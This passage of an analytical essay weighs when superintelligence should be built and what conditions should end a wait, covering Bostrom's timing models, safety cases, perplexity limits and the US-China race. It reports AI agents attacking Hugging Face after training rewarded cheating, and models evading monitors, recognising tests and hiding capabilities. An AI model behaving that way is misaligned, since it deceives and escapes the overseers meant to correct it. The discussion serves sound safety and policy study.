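| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
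| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years | 46.3 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years in the last row, but a reader on the forum LessWrong found that this is a typo for 31.4.

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further off it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people stand to lose, rather than 35 times as much, so it makes sense to be more careful. The formula for the best delay stays the same, except that the discount rate is added to m₀ + r.

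If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, a delay gives up more. But with 3% discounting and risk falling by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching while the risk is above 34%, because a short wait would improve the odds of reaching it.

The last column assumes that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom values x years of life, adjusted for discounting and quality, at x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with these preferences would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a longer life only if winning gave them at least 2.6 times as much life as they already expected.

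When the risk falls by 10% or 50% a year, the best delay differs by a few years at most across the four versions. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, the results differ much more. With a 50% risk, the best delays are zero, 29 years, zero and four years. These numbers are therefore not very reliable for anyone who thinks safety research is making very slow progress.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

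Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until superintelligence exists, but after that they can test it before wide deployment and use it to help with their research. Bostrom assumes that, from that point, the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which is how long the fast progress lasts. If developers could also build the system sooner, they should build it at once, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch five years earlier. Under the model's assumptions, launching earlier raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%.

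Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, adjusting the length of the pause to what they learn. In another of his models, developers test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. They do best if they launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. Bostrom cautions that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

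The strategy depends on the burst of progress after the system is built, and the rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives them some support, since OpenAI learned a good deal from its own agents in a few weeks. But nobody has measured how much those lessons reduced the risk from the next model.

Bostrom also assumes that a system does no harm between being built and launched. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a pause before deployment would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

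### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today. He argues that this lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as the mere result of a calculation, while policymakers may still act on it. Bostrom had answered similar criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also thought it plausible that people would quote the paper carelessly.

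Bostrom added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. A critic replied that someone can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction. The critic is right, and even a modest concern for the future changes the results a great deal. Another reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case where it was best to launch at once under the basic model, it was now best to wait at least four years.

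Bostrom himself argued for putting safety far above speed in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. On this view, every year of delay in spreading through space wastes resources that could have supported huge numbers of lives. But those resources will last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, for example, 10 million years would be 1% of its future.

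Even the impersonal view limits how long to wait, since something else might destroy civilisation first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and this replaces the 2.5% death rate in the earlier example, the best wait grows from 9 years to about 38, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. The two papers reach such different conclusions mainly because waiting does much less harm when ordinary deaths no longer account for most of it. Carlsmith takes the harm to people now alive seriously, but still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI quite a lot.

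### Who gains, who bears the risk and who decides

The models also assume that superintelligence would greatly extend life. One LessWrong reader called the 1,400 years arbitrary and said Bostrom could have picked a million or a billion. Bostrom agreed that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but said he meant it only to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. In the simplest model, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 77% even if a safe launch had only a one in ten chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing. But the model leaves out results worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

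A more important question is whether people could live longer some other way. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence. The paper does say that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would live to see the launch. Bostrom replied to the reader that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility weakens the case for hurrying, since developers could offer specialised medical tools while holding back a more dangerous general system.

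An average also doesn't show who benefits. Everyone would share the risk of extinction, but only a few people might be able to afford the treatments. Even if everyone could, the old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, because many of them would not survive a long wait. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year and would lose little by waiting. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch. He sets aside which countries or individuals would profit most.

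A LessWrong reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a bargain in which 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The two are equal in the simplest model, yet the second seems monstrous, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", since the model measures only life expectancy and ignores how gains and losses are distributed. He also argued that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

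Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

On LessWrong, Bostrom told another critic that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to inform it. He added that the decision about AI will probably not come from the most legitimate process anyway. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström, because a person who refuses superintelligence, unlike a patient who refuses surgery, still shares the risk once somebody else launches it.

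### Capability that builds up during a wait

Delay can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years, but chips and algorithms keep improving, so the effective computing power that a given budget buys doubles each year. Without the ban, developers would train models with two, four and then eight times today's computing power, and could learn from each. A ban would let the unused computing power build up as an "overhang", and the first model trained afterwards could use eight times as much straight away. That model would be no more powerful than it would have been otherwise, but nobody would have experience with the ones in between.

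Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme case, he writes, the pause might last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government could control them.

The argument goes back at least to the debate over the 2023 pause letter. That September, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that a pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, make a sudden jump in capability more likely, and push research into countries with looser rules. No pause took place, so her predictions remain untested. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them supports her first claim.

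A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that governments could restrict computing power and research on algorithms too, and that a real pause would end only when there was a consensus on safety. Such a pause would leave a much smaller overhang, but it would require far more control over companies and researchers. Chipmakers might also invest less if their largest customers could not train bigger models, although many customers would still want chips to run existing ones.

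A simpler remedy is to end the pause in steps. In the example, governments could allow twice today's computing power after three years, four times once developers had studied the results, and then eight times. The overhang would still exist, but developers could not use it all at once. This works only if governments can keep enforcing the limits after the pause, when every developer would have the means to exceed them.

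### Gradual release

The same reasoning applies to release. People learn how to live with AI partly by using it. Schools change their exams, companies find out which tasks they can trust it with, and regulators see harms that laboratory tests did not predict. If a company withholds two generations of models and releases only the third, society has to adapt to all three at once. OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023) argues that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

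GPT-2's staged release followed this approach on a small scale. But people learn from gradual release only what they are able to notice, and a weak model's behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a stronger one that can tell when someone is testing it. Adaptation also takes time. If a new generation of models arrives every few months and a law takes years, the law will lag behind even if each generation is released promptly. Releases also bring in revenue and investment, which can shorten the time before the next model.

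The argument for gradual release is therefore strong for models whose harms are limited and reversible, but much weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time something goes wrong, because nobody would have the chance to adapt afterwards.

### Which kinds of withholding create an overhang

A ban on training larger models creates an overhang if chips and algorithms keep improving. The overhang is smaller if the ban also covers those improvements. During the ban, society can still adapt to existing models, and may have more time to do so.

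If a developer withholds its models but keeps training new ones, its own staff get used to each model as it comes, while everyone else falls further behind. The longer this lasts, the greater the shock when the developer releases a model or someone steals one. Stopping both training and release keeps the gap from growing, although the public still has to adapt to whatever the developer has already built.

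Giving the public hosted access while keeping the weights private creates a much smaller overhang, because people can use the model and learn from it. They may still be unprepared for what others could do with an open-weight version. If a developer withholds only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, the public is unprepared only for those attacks.

Bostrom's own strategy could create an overhang of this kind. Moving quickly to superintelligence gives the public less time to learn from weaker systems, and pausing before deployment means only the developer has access to the most powerful one. A pause of a few months may do little harm in this respect. But if testers kept finding problems and the pause lasted for years, the public would be no better prepared for the system unless the developer released weaker versions in the meantime.

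## When safety mechanisms count as established

Anyone who proposes to withhold AI until it is safe has to explain what would end the wait. Somebody must decide which problems are serious enough to hold a model back and, if testers find none, whether they looked hard enough. The proposed conditions differ in what they measure, who judges the result and whether anyone could ever satisfy them.

### Scientific consensus and public support

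The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Pollsters can measure public support, but the statement does not specify which countries count or how large the majority must be.

Scientific consensus is harder to establish because it would have to cover systems nobody has built. Researchers could agree that a method of controlling AI works on existing models, and outsiders could repeat the experiments. But researchers would also have to agree that the method will keep working on much more capable systems, and they couldn't test that directly until the prohibition had ended.

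The *International AI Safety Report* has an expert panel that could be a model for a body that judges whether safety mechanisms are established, but the panel describes disagreements and does not vote on whether anyone may proceed. A panel that did vote would need a rule for how many dissenters it takes to block a "broad" consensus. The condition could be met one day under a lenient rule, but probably never would be if a determined minority could block it.

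### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The large AI companies' safety frameworks address narrower questions. A company lists dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that has one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open new ones. For example, a model that could find and exploit important software flaws by itself would count as High. OpenAI requires safeguards for High models before deployment, and for Critical models during development too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

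Companies can meet these conditions and regularly release models under them. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and it can also change the thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Such changes may improve a threshold or weaken it.

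It can be hard even to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

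Several frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

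Anthropic's policy once had a comparable provision in a footnote. In February 2026 the company went further and gave up its promise never to train a model without being sure in advance that its safeguards were adequate, as TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

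The usual defence of relaxation clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little once a careless rival has released an equally dangerous model. This is a good argument about misuse, since a criminal who can already use the rival's model gains little from a second one, but it is a poor argument about loss of control. If each company's model independently has a 2% chance of escaping control, adding a second careless company raises the chance that at least one escapes from 2% to almost 4%. A relaxation clause that covered only misuse would therefore be much easier to defend.

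### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires the developer to explain why the safeguards are enough, whereas a threshold triggers a fixed list of safeguards. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its frontier models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

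Anthropic had been writing something similar for a year. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models deployed that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

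Anthropic builds the August argument from eight claims. In simplified form they are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
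5. If known misalignment, or misalignment of that situational kind, did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if the misalignment is hidden and pervasive.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This form lets a critic attack a specific claim. Someone who doubts the sixth claim can still accept the conclusion if the first and third are strong. But the claims can fail together. A model with unexpectedly good covert abilities could undermine the first claim, hide the evidence against the third, and evade the safeguards in the fifth and sixth. Multiplying small failure probabilities as though they were independent would then make the risk look far too low.

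A safety case can also become paperwork for a conclusion its authors have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In support of its third claim, Anthropic argues partly that experience with its earlier models suggests hidden, pervasive misalignment is unlikely. That is legitimate evidence, and Anthropic offers other grounds too, but a good record with weaker models is the same kind of reassurance that misled the Nimrod engineers.

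Nobody can say in general whether a safety case could be made for a much stronger model, because the answer depends on how much doubt the evaluator will tolerate.

### Whether an outsider can confirm the claim

Three outside researchers from METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

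Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. An argument from limited capability needs less evidence. If a model cannot carry out a long act of sabotage without being caught, its motives matter much less, and testers can check whether it can by telling it to try its best. Relying on monitoring would require knowing what the monitors miss, and relying on alignment training would require knowing how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, which is difficult to learn when models can recognise tests.

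The private version contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. An outsider could therefore find the report's conclusion plausible but could not confirm it.

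Limited capability is also the only ground for reassurance that disappears as AI advances. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Once a model can do serious damage unnoticed, its developer has to rely on alignment and safeguards, the parts of the argument that METR's reviewers trusted least.

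More access helps outside assessors, but the public may still be unable to check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more private data, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The public therefore mostly had to trust METR's judgment, even though much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain.

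### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a condition that depends less on how anyone interprets a long argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

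log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. For a text of two tokens:

- A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a log-perplexity of (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.
- A better model that gives them 0.5 and 0.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

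OpenAI published these figures for its own models for the first time alongside the essay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, a model in that range would give the correct next token a probability of about 50% (as a geometric mean), compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

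He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse at about the same point. One of them is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI to some concrete standard. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow. Stanciuc notes that he does not propose a level or start date for the first limit.

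Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes:

- **Companies are hard to compare.** They measure perplexity on different text and divide it into tokens differently.
- **The number does not reveal what a model can do.** Nobody can read off from 0.7 whether a model can design a weapon.
- **It leaves out progress after pretraining.** Developers go on to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.
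- **The floor is unknown.** Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity cannot fall forever, but nobody knows how low it can go.

A limit on log-perplexity per token has a practical problem, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of e⁻¹². If one company's system splits the sentence into 12 tokens and another's into 16, their log-perplexities per token are 1 and 0.75, even though the models predict the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the arithmetic, since everyone could divide by the number of characters instead. Larsen and his co-authors also think a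 third party could easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

A more serious problem is that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. OpenAI's figures show little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including models that could reason through hard problems.

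### Anthropic's response

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. To show how much loss misses, he compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

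| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's next concern is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen and his co-authors give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

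He also worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models misaligned. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments and evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded cheating before the attack on Hugging Face fits that concern.

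A limit on perplexity might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity gained capability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into the later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add to the standard later.

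Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the numbers. Pachocki also wants "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than they might seem from the argument over loss.

Both focus on when developers should stop, and neither settles how they would prove that continuing is safe. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. Pachocki's milestone shows the difficulty, because a developer can build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors without knowing how well it works. Testers could count how many forbidden acts the monitor catches, but, as with alignment training, a good score would cover only the kinds of acts they had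 thought of.

### A permanent ban or an empty promise

A condition strict enough to guarantee safety may never be met. Suppose a rule requires 95% confidence that an AI agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million. If the tasks are independent, testers would have to run about 3 million (ln 20 divided by the permitted failure rate) without a disaster. A large company could run that many, but if its agents then did a million tasks a day, it could satisfy the rule and still average almost one disaster a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same when it knows it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind cannot establish either assumption.

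Requiring certainty that safety mechanisms work makes a temporary restriction on powerful AI permanent. Some people accept this. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, includes no condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Others who demand certainty end up supporting a permanent ban without having argued for one.

A safety condition may not constrain a developer that both sets it and judges whether it has been met. Even an honest developer can pass an unsafe model by repeating a test enough times. If the test wrongly passes such a model 10% of the time, and the developer runs it ten times, adjusting the model slightly between runs, the chance of at least one pass is about 65%, assuming independent results. Commercial pressure makes it tempting to stop testing after the first pass.

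In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He may well mean it, but the promise depends on what the company believes, and outsiders cannot tell whether it should already have changed its mind.

### Graded conditions, outside evaluators and a rising burden of proof

A compromise between these extremes is to set a different condition for each step. A developer might use a model internally once it has shown that the model cannot evade its monitors, offer it to customers once safeguards against misuse have withstood outside attacks, and publish its weights only if the model would be acceptable without safeguards. Each condition is easier to check than a general claim that the model is safe, and a developer that makes a mistake at an early step still has time to correct it. This approach works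 less well for training a much stronger model, because the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do before anyone can test it.

Outside evaluators could judge whether safety mechanisms are established. Amodei wants companies to give them access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators inside a company can see failed tests and internal arguments that are left out of published reports, and could count how many times the company repeated a test before the model passed. But they depend on the company for access, may come to share its assumptions, and can't stop a release by objecting. Amodei separately proposes that the government should be able to block a model's deployment after a third party has assessed it for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then act on an evaluator's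 findings, although the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

The burden of proof could also rise as models become more capable. Amodei compares today's models to aircraft, which regulators test before they fly, and thinks future models may be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules. The developer of a weak model would only have to show that the model cannot do much harm. The developer of a stronger one would have to show that the safeguards work even if the model is misaligned, and eventually that the model can be trusted where safeguards might fail.

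A burden that rises with capability requires a measure of capability that developers cannot easily get around. Governments have often used the computing power used in training as that measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, when companies were already finding other ways to improve their models. Faisal reports that Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California's law uses to define a frontier model. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Tests of finished models would be a better measure, as long as evaluators could tell when a model was hiding what it can do.

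Under such a rule, the models that METR's reviewers assessed could probably stay in use, since the reviewers thought them too limited to pose a high risk. But once a model could sabotage its developer's work undetected, the developer would need evidence about alignment or monitoring strong enough to convince an outsider. Nobody has yet produced such evidence, so that model would be withheld until researchers did.

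## The objection that rivals will not wait

A developer that withholds a model until researchers find such evidence stops only its own work, and its competitors may carry on. Critics of waiting conclude that restraint by one company or country can make everyone less safe. Their argument has three premises:

1. Others can build comparable systems.
2. They will not stop if we do.
3. They are less careful than we are, or would use the power worse.

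If all three are true, waiting alone lets the most powerful systems fall into worse hands, which raises the danger.

The argument has influenced US policy for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's limits on China's access to advanced chips partly to a belief that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

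### Amodei's version and Anthropic's

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe was so simple that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he argued that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.

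He did see room for a slight slowdown. Democracies could set autocracies back a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) applies the argument to China. It claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. It warns that China may otherwise catch up with or overtake them, and use AI to automate repression and strengthen its army. It adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models with fewer precautions, and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

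### Whether rivals can build comparable systems

The premise that rivals will not wait is true of the leading American companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

China's position is less clear. In May Anthropic put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. The gap in hardware is much larger. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

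These percentages can't be converted directly into months. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, for example, it would take about 2.9 years to grow from 4% of a rival's present level to 100%. Yet most estimates put the models themselves months apart. Anthropic says this is because Chinese laboratories have talented staff, exploit loopholes in the chip controls and distil American models. A comparison of two chipmakers also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use remotely in foreign data centres.

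*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the US government in September to crack down on both practices. Stricter controls might make Chinese companies release models less often.

The effect on the American lead would depend on how much each release improved on the last. If a Chinese company released a model every 12 months instead of every six, but each was as good as it would have been on the old schedule, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The company would then fall only about three months further behind. But if each release brought no more progress than before, the company would advance at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year.

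Anthropic's account of distillation also weakens Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast. A laboratory that copies the leader's models has less to copy when the leader stops making better ones. Chinese developers would still advance during an American pause, but probably more slowly than they do now.

Some critics doubt that a lead of a few months would decide much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the contest will be decided within two years. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative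 AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's paper now gives 2028. A forecast that slips by a year can still be roughly right, but each slip makes it harder to argue that there is no time to wait.

### Whether rivals would carry on

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought slowing down was untenable. Puel describes the change in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) and says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's new essay almost at once. Berkowitz also reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down. A few days earlier, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

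These statements make it less certain that American companies would keep racing regardless, but they committed the companies to very little. Amodei promised to take only one step alone, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access inside Anthropic, and that does not in itself slow development. The steps that would limit the pace depend on other companies and governments. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei has therefore given up the claim that nobody can slow AI down, but he still opposes an American pause that China does not join.

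China's response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

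Amodei had asked Washington to tighten the restrictions on China and had not offered to stop, so this reaction is weak evidence of what China would do if the United States stopped. But it suggests that China is unlikely to treat a slowdown as a joint project if the plan is also designed to keep China behind.

### Whether rivals are more dangerous

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. In 2025 only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results, and none had done so for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese laboratories also often publish the weights of dual-use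 models.

This is good evidence about misuse, but it does not show which country would be better at keeping control of a much stronger system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which publishes many safety evaluations. If the main danger is loss of control, the difference between the two countries may be smaller than the refusal rates suggest.

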